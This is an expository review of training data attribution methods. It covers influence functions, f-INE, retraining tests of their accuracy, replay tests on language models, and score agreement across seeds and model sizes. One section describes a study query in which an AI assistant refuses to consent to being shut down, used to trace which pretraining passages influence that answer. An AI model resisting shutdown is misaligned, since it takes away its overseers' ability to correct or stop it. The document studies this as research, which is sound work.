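The paper uses two suspect training examples to show why average effects aren't enough. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second has a 10% chance of raising it by 1 point and otherwise does nothing, so the average effect is also 0.1 points. A developer who will retrain only once and wants a reliable gain should remove the first. But a developer who plans to train ten models and keep the best should remove the second, because the chance that at least one run gets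 the large gain is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

An observer's guesses can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a guess that the example was missing when it was there, and a miss is the reverse. Suppose seed noise adds a random amount to each run's accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the observer tolerates false alarms in 0.1% of runs, they will detect the removal of the first example 0.3% of the time and of the second about 6% of the time. If they tolerate false alarms in half of all runs, those rates rise to 63% for the first and 55% for the second. Which example's removal is easier to detect depends on the tolerance for false alarms, so neither example is more influential in every respect.

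*f-INE* gets back to a single ranking by using the fact that training consists of many small updates. As the number of updates grows, the combined evidence from all of them approaches the problem of distinguishing two bell curves of equal width. One number, μ, then describes the whole trade-off:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here, α is the false-alarm rate, β is the miss rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. When μ is 0, the observer can only guess. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the observer misses 74% of removals when μ is 1 and 9% when μ is 3. A sign gives the direction of the effect.

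This doesn't fully resolve the puzzle, because the paper's result about combining updates gives only an upper limit on the influence for the final model. The final accuracies therefore needn't follow two bell curves, and a training example could still have a rare but large effect that μ would describe poorly.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so the *f-INE* algorithm estimates it during one run. After each epoch, it computes the gradient dot product of the query with each of two random batches, one that includes the example and one that doesn't. To reduce the dependence between epochs, it subtracts the corresponding dot products computed on a second model trained alongside the first. It then searches for the threshold that best separates the two sets of values. These values vary mostly because they come from different moments of one run, so the algorithm relies on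 that variation being a good substitute for the variation between seeds.

The MNIST test in which two images trade places in the training order gives some support for this. *f-INE* also measures how consistently each method selects the same influential images across several training seeds. The consistency score is the number of images that two runs both select divided by the number that at least one selects. The paper's conference poster reports the scores.

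| Method | Score when the image comes earlier | Score when it comes later | Consistency across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 8.65 | 3.42 | 0.567 |
| TracIn | 9.86 | 3.87 | 0.564 |
| TRAK | 6.04 | 3.52 | 0.736 |
| *f-INE* | 2.76 | 2.44 | 0.938 |

If two runs select the same number of images, they share about 72% of them at a consistency of 0.567 and about 97% at 0.938. However, greater consistency didn't make *f-INE* much more useful for finding errors. When a fifth of the MNIST images were deliberately mislabeled, it found them only 0.05% better than TracIn.

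The larger test used Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The experimenters fine-tuned it on a set of instructions to which they had added 50 examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden and 50 on abortion. They compared *f-INE* with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages, over saved checkpoints, the cosine between the gradients of a training example and the query. Over three seeds, *f-INE* placed more than 60% of the slanted Biden examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS.

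One of these examples was a story about Biden's childhood with a few sceptical remarks. LESS scored it 0.04 because its average gradient cosine was close to that of the comparison batches. *f-INE* scored it 2.64 and ranked it in the top tenth because its cosine was unusually different from theirs at some checkpoints. Comparing whole distributions can therefore identify examples that comparing averages would miss.

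The *f-INE* scores also varied less than the LESS scores. Variation for each training example is the standard deviation of its three scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the dataset, it was 64% lower for *f-INE*.

That comparison probably favors *f-INE*, because the ratio becomes very large when the mean is near zero. Scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.2 from three seeds give a ratio of about 4.6. Adding 2 to each score reduces the ratio to 0.08, although the scores vary by the same amount. LESS averages cosines, which are often close to zero, whereas *f-INE* reports the largest value of μ it can find. *f-INE* also varied less among the top-ranked examples, where near-zero means should be less of a problem, but a comparison of rankings would be more convincing. Because every run started from the same pretrained Llama weights, the test also doesn't cover differences between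 models pretrained separately.

### Explaining one trained model

These methods mostly describe a training procedure, which is what a developer choosing data for the next model needs. An auditor investigating a released model needs to explain the particular run that produced it. If an image had a large effect because it came early in that run, a score that ignores order will leave out part of the explanation.

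*Distributional Training Data Attribution* states that a method should aim to match the distribution of models, "not the exact model". *f-INE* notes that some applications need values for a specific training run, and points to methods that assign credit during the run itself. Unrolled differentiation can also produce values for a specific run if the analyst fixes the seed and data order, but the analyst then has to follow the original run from beginning to end.

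Averages over training runs can still provide evidence about a single model. Suppose that 10% of models trained with a certain medical leaflet give dangerous advice, compared with 2% of models trained without it. If each run with the leaflet is paired with a run that has the same seed but no leaflet, both models give the dangerous advice in at most 2% of pairs. So at least 8 of every 10 models that give the advice after training with the leaflet would not have given it without the leaflet. If an auditor knows only that a released model was trained with the leaflet and gives the advice, that is good evidence that the leaflet caused it.

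The evidence is much weaker when the behaviour is common even without the leaflet. If 50% of models give the advice with the leaflet and 45% without it, the share of dangerous models that would have been safe without the leaflet could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Training more models would make the estimates of 50% and 45% more precise, but it wouldn't narrow that range. To find out whether the leaflet was responsible in one particular model, the auditor would have to repeat that model's run with the same seed and data order, leaving out only the leaflet.

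## Deeper and wider networks checked against retraining

Score agreement doesn't show whether a model's influence scores accurately predict the effect of retraining that same model without an example. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020; presented at ICLR 2021) is the best-known test of this accuracy. It found that influence functions often failed in deeper and wider networks. Three later groups disputed what the failures meant.

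### From Iris to ImageNet

The smallest networks in the test sorted iris flowers into three species, using a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. Basu and colleagues could invert the exact Hessian for these networks. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, removed one training flower, and continued from the trained weights for another 7,500 steps. The query was the test flower with the highest loss. For the top sixth of the training flowers, they compared the actual change in the query's loss with the change the influence function predicted.

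For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. In a deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

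For image classifiers, they used two queries per network, the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and after each removal continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. The smallest network had 2,600 parameters, and LeNet had 44,000. The VGG and ResNet networks were much deeper, and their names include their number of layers. The table gives the rank correlations.

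| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
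| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Influence scores generally become less accurate from the top of the table to the bottom, but size isn't the only influence on accuracy. Scores for VGG13 were more accurate on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which Basu and colleagues attributed to the network having less spare capacity on the harder dataset. Weight decay made scores much more accurate for the smallest network, but three of the larger networks had more accurate scores on CIFAR-10 without it.

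Each figure also comes from a single query and 40 training images. Two unrelated lists of 40 items have a rank correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The choice of query matters even more, since the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries in a separate test of the small network. In that test, it was also much lower for training images with middling influence scores than for the top 100.

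The largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. For two random queries, the correlations were below 0.15. However, training for two more epochs on the full dataset changed the loss on one query by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph, so the low correlations may be due as much to poor measurements as to poor predictions.

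### Why curvature estimates get worse

An influence function uses the curvature at the trained weights and treats it as constant when the weights move. Suppose a one-parameter model has ten training examples and a curvature of 0.06, and one example has a gradient of 3. The formula predicts that removing that example will shift the parameter by 3 / 0.06 / 10, or 5. But if the curvature rises to 6 once the parameter has moved by 1, the actual shift is only 1.04.

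Basu and colleagues found that the highest curvature and the error in the predicted weight changes both grew with network depth, and suggested that the higher curvature partly explains the larger error. But high curvature alone wouldn't cause this error, because the formula would be nearly exact if the curvature stayed constant, however high it was. The highest curvature is therefore only a rough indicator of how quickly the curvature changes nearby.

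Extra parameters also create more flat directions in the loss. In the Iris network trained without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, which probably explains why it helped so much there.

In larger networks, analysts can't invert the Hessian exactly, so they often approach the answer in small steps. Along a direction with curvature c and query gradient v, each step replaces the current estimate h with

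v + (1 − c)h

If v is 1 and the curvature c is 0.5, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2. The estimates converge only when c is between 0 and 2, so the analyst has to scale down the whole loss if any direction has a higher curvature. If the highest curvature is 100 and the analyst divides the loss by 100, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 ends up at 0.0001. After 1,000 steps, its estimate has reached less than 10% of the correct value. Greater depth raises the highest curvature, so the analyst must scale the loss down further, and the estimates for flat directions converge even more slowly. Where the curvature is negative, the estimate grows without limit unless damping cancels out the negative curvature.

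The method also measures the curvature on a random training example at each step, which adds noise. On Iris, it gave slightly lower correlations than the exact inverse, and the difference was larger in deeper networks. Most of the decline on Iris must therefore have another cause.

### Objections to the retraining test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width on accuracy. The highest curvature still rose with network size, but without a significant loss of accuracy. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

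But their version may have been easier for influence functions, because they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its weights. With the earlier layers frozen, retraining means fitting a simple classifier to fixed features, which is a nearly convex problem however deep the network is. Basu and colleagues don't mention such a restriction, so the two Iris results may not be directly comparable.

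Epifano and colleagues also found that influence estimates were inaccurate on larger networks. The estimates correlated significantly with retraining results only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and their accuracy fell sharply for LeNet and VGG13. They argued that the retraining procedure could be the cause. During retraining, the query's loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, suggesting that the model had left the minimum where they had computed the influence function. The loss after retraining would then include changes unrelated to the removed example.

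Basu and colleagues had defended the procedure by comparing it with retraining from scratch, which gave similar weights and similar correlations with the influence function. But in the ImageNet test the loss changed substantially even when no example was removed, which supports the objection.

Epifano and colleagues also criticised rank correlation, giving two cases that both scored about 0.85 although the predicted sizes were accurate in only one. Inaccurate sizes matter less to an auditor who only needs to know which documents to read first. They acknowledged that they couldn't identify where the retraining procedure fails. Their results are therefore good evidence against treating the earlier correlations as a reliable measure of accuracy, but they don't show that influence functions are accurate in large networks.

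### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues measured how much each difference between retraining and an influence function contributes to the mismatch. They started with retraining from the original random weights and made five changes in turn:

1. Start from the trained weights (the warm-start gap).
2. Penalise movement away from those weights, as damping does (the proximity gap).
3. Replace the training labels with the model's own predictions, so that retraining doesn't simply finish incomplete training (the non-convergence gap).
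4. Replace the network with a linear approximation (linearisation error).
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately (solver error).

The first three changes alter what the influence function estimates, and the last two introduce errors into the estimate. Bae and colleagues tested classifiers, regression models, image-compressing networks and a two-layer language model. In every task, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch. The non-convergence gap was the largest for the language model, which they stopped training early to avoid overfitting.

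The quantity that remains after the third change is the proximal Bregman response. If θₛ stands for the trained weights and N for the number of training examples, it is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second rewards a higher loss on example z, and setting ε to 1/N matches the weight z loses when it is removed from the training data. The third keeps the model's weights close to θₛ, and the damping λ sets the strength of this penalty.

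Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output y on training example i has moved from the old output yₛ:

Dᵢ = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

If the loss is half the squared error, the divergence simplifies to ½(y − yₛ)². Suppose the correct answer for a training example is 10 and the model predicts 7. Ordinary retraining would keep pulling the prediction towards 10, even if the removed example had nothing to do with the error. The divergence is zero at 7, so the prediction changes only in response to the removal.

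When ε is zero, θₛ already minimises the whole expression, even if the original training stopped early. Raising ε slightly pushes the weights in the direction of the training gradient ∇L(z). The divergences resist with a curvature equal to the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, and the penalty adds λ in every direction. The weights therefore shift by

ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Multiplying this shift by the query gradient gives the damped influence function, so this function is the exact rate at which the proximal Bregman response changes as ε moves away from zero.

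Bae and colleagues removed 20 random images, one at a time, from the training data of MNIST networks. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence function's estimates and each measured change in the loss.

| Network | Retraining from original weights | Retraining from trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
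| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, all the correlations in the first column are compatible with zero. The columns for the two kinds of retraining also differ, which casts doubt on the earlier claim that they are interchangeable. LeNet's ordinary correlation was 0.93, so its figure of 0.52 may understate how well the influence function works for the images with the largest effects.

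In another test on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any part of the mismatch. Wider networks had lower linearisation error because they behave more linearly. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap, so it made the estimate more accurate while moving it further from ordinary retraining.

Grosse and colleagues adopted this interpretation of influence functions for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a response to the original formula's poor performance, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still uses it to justify damped Gauss-Newton curvature.

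The proximal Bregman response may be enough for finding mislabelled examples, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model would have given dangerous advice without a particular leaflet in its training data. The method starts from a model that has already learned from the leaflet and discourages changes to that model's other predictions. Its results also depend on the model's trained weights, so they differ between seeds.

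### Influence that fades during training

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence scores and found ways around four of them. One of the four was that the loss must be convex, but they proved that the Hessian only needs to be invertible at the trained weights. A slightly altered loss then has a matching solution nearby, and the influence function gives the direction to it. However, retraining isn't guaranteed to end at that solution.

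Another problematic assumption is that the Hessian can be inverted. In Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the usual damping was about 0.0001, far too small to cancel it. They recommended keeping only the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, whether upwards or downwards, and holding the weights fixed in the others.

They also considered two assumptions about the course of training. Influence functions don't account for how the model reached its final weights. TracIn uses checkpoints from training, but it sums the effects of separate steps as if an early change had no effect on later ones. Unrolled differentiation includes that effect through its −ηHr term.

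They could not fix the assumption that a small change to the data causes a proportionally small change in the weights. They proved an upper limit on the distance between the original and altered runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates used so far. To see whether real models diverge like this, they took partly trained BERT and ResNet models and continued training with extra weight on 16 examples. The distance from the unaltered run did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. Even if the distance doubled only every 100 steps, it would be about 1,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

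Schioppa and colleagues ran a second experiment to test the effect on accuracy. They reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples and tracked the loss on 16 queries as training continued. After a few steps, influence scores for BERT predicted the changes in loss well, but the correlation soon dropped to around zero. The correlation for ResNet started lower and also declined. They kept the data order and other random choices fixed, so seed noise can't explain the decline.

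These results seem to conflict with the small linearisation errors that Bae and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the proximal Bregman response holds the model close to its trained weights, whereas ordinary training lets small changes grow. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence scores should be predictive only over short periods of further training. They used the scores to correct errors with at most 50 fine-tuning steps on influential examples. For BERT, this worked much better than fine-tuning on random examples, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate by only 2%.

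### Replaying a language model's training

Recent accuracy tests on language models avoid some of these problems by following a specific training run. In trajectory-specific leave-one-out retraining, the experimenter repeats the run with the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order, but leaves one example out of one update. The resulting change in the query's loss is the true effect for that run.

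*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used replays to test AdamW-influence, a form of unrolled differentiation. AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, adjusts the size of each parameter's update using running averages of past gradients, so removing an example also changes how the model learns from later ones. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, which uses only the current gradient for each update.

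With GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW-influence had a rank correlation of 0.842 with the true effects, compared with 0.480 for the version that assumes plain gradient descent. At ten times that learning rate, the AdamW-influence correlation fell to 0.734. With Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, it fell from 0.665 to 0.276 as the learning rate rose from 0.0000005 to 0.000006. In tests on MNIST, Deng and colleagues also found that the influence estimates were less accurate for examples used early in training, when more updates remained. Both patterns fit the earlier finding that small changes grow as training continues.

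Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran a replay test on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They continued training each pretrained model for one pass over 512 short Wikipedia passages, in 16 updates of 32 passages each. They then replayed the training 50 times, leaving out one randomly chosen passage each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 new passages. They used high numerical precision and turned off all sources of randomness in the calculations so that they could measure tiny differences.

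The comparison included MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025. It differentiates the query's loss with respect to each example's weight, working backwards through the entire training run. The table gives average rank correlations with the true effects, and a dash means the method exceeded the memory or disk space limits.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
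|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all gradient entries | 0.845 | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradient entries | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| SOURCE (approximate unrolling) | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |

The two best results come from methods that follow every update, but neither could run on the larger models within the test's limits. The sampled version of AdamW-influence uses ten random sets of 8,192 gradient entries per layer. These cover a smaller share of a larger model, which may explain some of the method's decline as models get larger. EK-FAC also does worse on the larger models, even though it uses all the entries. However, the three models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

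### Accurate scores that disagree between seeds

As in the GPT2-small test described earlier, replaying a fixed run removes seed noise because both versions share the same random choices. If the query's loss is 3.20 after training on all the data and 3.21 after a replay without one passage, then that passage lowered the loss by 0.01.

But the passage's effect can differ between seeds. With a second seed, the loss might be 3.25 on all the data and 3.245 without the passage, so the passage raised the loss by 0.005 in that run. A perfect attribution method would then give the passage a positive score under the first seed and a negative score under the second, so its scores would disagree even though it was completely accurate in both replay tests.

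The first section's calculation for two sets of scores with unrelated errors (0.3 × 0.3) needs one more factor when the true effects also differ between runs. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores and the true effects within each run, and r the correlation between the true effects in the two runs. The expected score agreement is

ρ² r

With ρ at 0.845, this is about 0.71 if the true effects are identical in both runs. If r is only 0.043, as K and Søgaard found for small networks with different initial weights, the agreement would be about 0.03. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, so it's only approximate for rank correlations like these.)

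Liu and colleagues used one seed for each model, so their experiment doesn't measure r. For their set-up, r is probably much higher than 0.043, because every run, unlike separately pretrained models, would start from the same pretrained weights and make only 16 small updates.

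## The same pretraining documents scored by a 7B and a 35B language model

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) computed influence scores for the same documents under two models from the AI company Cohere, one with about 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with about 35 billion (35B), and found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores. This is the most direct evidence on whether separately pretrained language models give the same documents similar scores, which replaying one model's training run can't show.

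The study's main aim was to learn whether language models solve maths problems by retrieving memorised answers or by applying general procedures. The comparison between the two models is one paragraph in an appendix, so it lacks some checks that a study of stability would need.

### Five million documents and 36 shared questions

Both models belong to Cohere's Command R series and were trained on the same data. Scoring all of it would take about as much compute as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues randomly sampled six documents from every training batch, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They fitted EK-FAC to each model using the same 100,000 documents and damping setting.

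Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required step-by-step mathematics. For the mathematics, the 7B model did two-step arithmetic, the 35B model solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. Both models answered the same 20 slope questions, and 16 of the factual questions were also the same. For each of these 36 questions, Ruis and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists of 5 million influence scores.

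The average correlation was 0.02. For the slope questions it was 0.03, which implies about 0.01 for the factual questions. The highest correlation for a single question was 0.19, for "What is the capital of Belgium?", and all the others were below 0.11. Without the Belgium question, the factual average is roughly zero.

Different questions put to the same model often produced much more similar scores:

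| Lists of scores compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same question, 7B and 35B | 0.02 |
| Same slope question, 7B and 35B | 0.03 |
| Two slope questions, both 7B | 0.32 |
| Two linear-equation questions, both 35B | 0.16 |
| Two factual questions, both 7B | 0.06 |
| Two factual questions, both 35B | 0.03 |

The 7B model's scores for one slope question predict its scores for another slope question about ten times better than they predict the 35B model's scores for the same question. Some pairs of questions within a model reached 0.96.

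A correlation of 0.96 would be impossible if each list were mainly random error specific to one question. But a model's lists can also share errors, because they all use the same document gradients and approximate curvature. For example, a document with an unusually large gradient may get an extreme score on many questions. Such errors would raise the correlations within a model but not between models, so the high correlations in the table don't show that the scores are accurate.

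Ruis and colleagues took the low correlation to mean that the 35B model relies on very different pretraining data than the 7B model does. They linked this to Grosse and colleagues' earlier finding that influence becomes more abstract as models grow.

### More abstract influence in larger models

Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one of their queries, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passages included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew talk to its computer, Hal, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

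Another query was a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. One of the top passages for the smallest model came from a court case about the clips on a lift cable, while one of the top passages for the largest model worked out how many friends each person in a group has.

Grosse and colleagues also tested influence across languages. For two queries, they took the ten most influential English passages under each model, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same passages against the translations. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, and their influence grew steadily with model size.

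The results for some queries changed much less between models. When the query was a famous quotation, the top 100 passages for every model all contained near-identical text. For simple facts, such as which index economists use to measure inflation, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer. This is consistent with the near-zero correlations on most of the factual questions that Ruis and colleagues asked, because passages containing the answer can rank highly for two models without being the same passages.

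These findings come mostly from reading the passages at the top of each ranking. Grosse and colleagues also set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they couldn't tell whether such scores were errors. They checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response at only one language model size, 810 million parameters. However, poorer estimates in the larger models would probably have made the top passages look less relevant, and they looked more relevant instead.

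A later study, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives partial support for the pattern in small models. Its method estimates influence without a Hessian by making many small random changes to the trained weights and recording the loss on each training passage and on the query. A passage scores high if its loss tends to rise and fall with the query's.

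They applied this method and EK-FAC to the open model Pythia-2.8B, using one of the queries from Grosse and colleagues. The passages that scored highest under the new method shared common tokens with the query, including full stops and the words "for" and "to". But the search covered only 400 passages, which may not have included any on a related theme. When Kreer and colleagues scored individual tokens instead of whole passages, the same model linked words to their translations and synonyms, such as "She" and the French "elle". Even fairly small models therefore seem to learn some relationships beyond shared wording.

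The evidence that influence changes with model size is reasonably good, particularly because influence across languages rose with each increase in size over four models. Random differences between training runs would be unlikely to produce that trend. But it doesn't show that size explains a correlation of 0.02 between two models, one five times the size of the other.

### Different answers and inaccurate scores

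Ruis and colleagues scored each model on its own answer, and the two models usually answered a question differently. Both models gave exactly the same answer to the Belgium question, which had the highest correlation. This is only one case, but it suggests that differences in wording account for part of the disagreement between the scores. Scoring the same answer under both models would remove this problem. Grosse and colleagues did this with their four models, using assistant answers from a larger model.

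Ruis and colleagues also combined two versions of each model, taking the query gradients from the version fine-tuned to follow instructions and the document gradients and curvature from the base version. This ignores any change fine-tuning made to a parameter's role. If fine-tuning changed the 7B and 35B models differently, the mismatch would lower the agreement between their scores.

To save computing time, Ruis and colleagues split the matrices that EK-FAC uses into two blocks for the 7B model and four for the 35B model, ignoring the entries between blocks. They also compressed the query gradients. On GPT-2, scores computed with these shortcuts correlated with full EK-FAC scores at 0.95 for two blocks and 0.93 for four. If the errors are unrelated and no larger in the Cohere models, they would limit the correlation between the two models' scores to about 0.88, so the shortcuts probably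 aren't the main source of disagreement.

EK-FAC's own error probably matters far more. In the replay test described earlier, its accuracy was 0.402 on a 7-billion-parameter model. If it were equally accurate on both models here, the earlier formula for expected agreement, ρ²r, would give a correlation of only 0.16 even if every document had the same effect in both. Kreer and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.221 for EK-FAC on a fine-tuned 14-million-parameter model, which would lower the limit to 0.05. An observed correlation of 0.02 would imply that the true effects correlate at about 0.12 with the first accuracy and 0.41 with the second. Both accuracy figures come from short periods of further training, so they are only a rough guide to pretraining.

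Ruis and colleagues did find that EK-FAC scores help identify influential training examples. They fine-tuned another 7B model from Cohere on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the fine-tuning without 2,000 of them. Accuracy fell to 38% when they removed the examples with the highest scores, compared with 57% when they removed examples at random. But they removed a quarter of a small fine-tuning set, which should have a much larger effect than removing one document from pretraining, and they didn't repeat the test with the 35B model.

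The 35B scores also show signs of noise. For one slope question, the most influential document was a page about lunar eclipse times in 1946. No other question had an unrelated document in first place, but Ruis and colleagues noticed irrelevant documents further down the 35B rankings more often. They saw none in the 7B rankings. They suggested that these documents simply have large gradients, but allowed that their influence might be genuine.

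In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings across several tasks, partly because of errors in approximating the curvature. Kreer and colleagues sometimes got different results when they repeated the EK-FAC calculation on Pythia-2.8B with the same settings. They thought this happened because EK-FAC estimates curvature from randomly sampled model outputs. Fitting EK-FAC twice to the same 7B model would show how much of the disagreement comes from this sampling.

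Pearson correlation adds further uncertainty because a few documents with extreme scores can dominate it. Grosse and colleagues found that the highest scores follow a power law, and for some queries the fitted power law had an infinite standard deviation. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that Pearson correlations varied more than rank correlations in tests against retraining. Ruis and colleagues reported neither a rank correlation nor the overlap between the two models' top documents.

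More recent results suggest that influence scores from models of different sizes can agree much more closely than this. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compared the top and bottom examples in the influence rankings of several open models. The 1B and 7B versions of OLMo2 shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom ones. The paper treats overlaps of 12% to 15% between one model's bottom examples and other models' top examples as unusually large, so the OLMo2 figures are probably well above chance. But they aren't directly comparable with a Pearson correlation over 5 million documents.

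### No second seed at either size

Ruis and colleagues had only one model of each size, which is the largest gap in their comparison. The two models differ in their random initial weights as well as in size, and there is no measurement of how well two 7B models with different seeds would agree. When K and Søgaard changed only the initial weights of tiny networks trained on MNIST, the correlation between influence scores fell to 0.023. Its similarity to the correlation of 0.02 between the 7B and 35B scores may be a coincidence, but the MNIST result shows that a new seed alone can make scores disagree this much.

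With several seeds at each size, an experimenter could separate the two effects. Let r_AB be the average correlation between a 7B and a 35B model, r_AA the correlation between two 7B models with different seeds, and r_BB the same for two 35B models. Each model's scores consist of a part common to all models of that size and a part specific to one run. If the run-specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between the two common parts is

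r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

Psychologists use this correction to estimate how strongly two traits are related when the tests for both are unreliable. The table applies it to the observed 0.02 under four assumptions about how well two seeds would agree.

| Assumed correlation between seeds, at both sizes | Correlation between the common parts |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 |

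In the first row, size makes no difference to which documents matter on average, and all the disagreement comes from seeds and estimation error. In the last row, the two sizes depend on different documents. Ruis and colleagues' interpretation is correct only if agreement between seeds is well above 0.02.

The models for such a test already exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) explains that runs of the same size differ only in the seed. Ten seeds would give 45 pairs of models at each size and 100 pairs across any two sizes.

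No one appears to have published a comparison of influence scores across these runs, or across any other language models pretrained separately with only the seed changed. *PolyPythias* measured how often the models chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* measured their social biases. The largest models in the suite have 410 million parameters, so comparing them would give only a rough idea of how well influence scores agree between seeds at 7B.

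The closest results for language concern self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) trained a sentiment classifier with three seeds and found rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between the seeds' self-influence scores. This agreement probably doesn't extend to other queries. Training on an example almost always helps the model with that example, so the self-influence score is unlikely to change sign, and it mainly reflects how unusual the example is.

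Measuring self-influence by retraining can require many models. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) used 1,000 models and found that the variation in its estimates became negligible only when each estimate was based on about 500.

A further hint comes from image classifiers. Kreer and colleagues repeated a whole LDS experiment on CIFAR-10, including the retraining, with five seeds. EK-FAC and their own method had similar LDS values within each seed, but the values varied substantially from one seed to another.

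A correlation of 0.02 is discouraging for an auditor who has only the 7B model and wants to find the documents that influenced the 35B model. Averaging the scores of several 7B models trained with different seeds should help if the low correlation comes from seed differences, but it won't if the cause is model size.

### Conclusions that both models support

Ruis and colleagues reached the same main conclusions for both models despite the low correlation. In each model, a document tended to have similar influence on different slope questions. Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The most influential documents for the two models also had similar content and sources.

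| Finding | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 2 of 40 | None |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| StackExchange in the top 50 for mathematical questions, relative to its share of the training data | 50 times | 62 times |
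| Wikipedia in the top 50 for factual questions, relative to its share of the training data | 5 times | 6 times |

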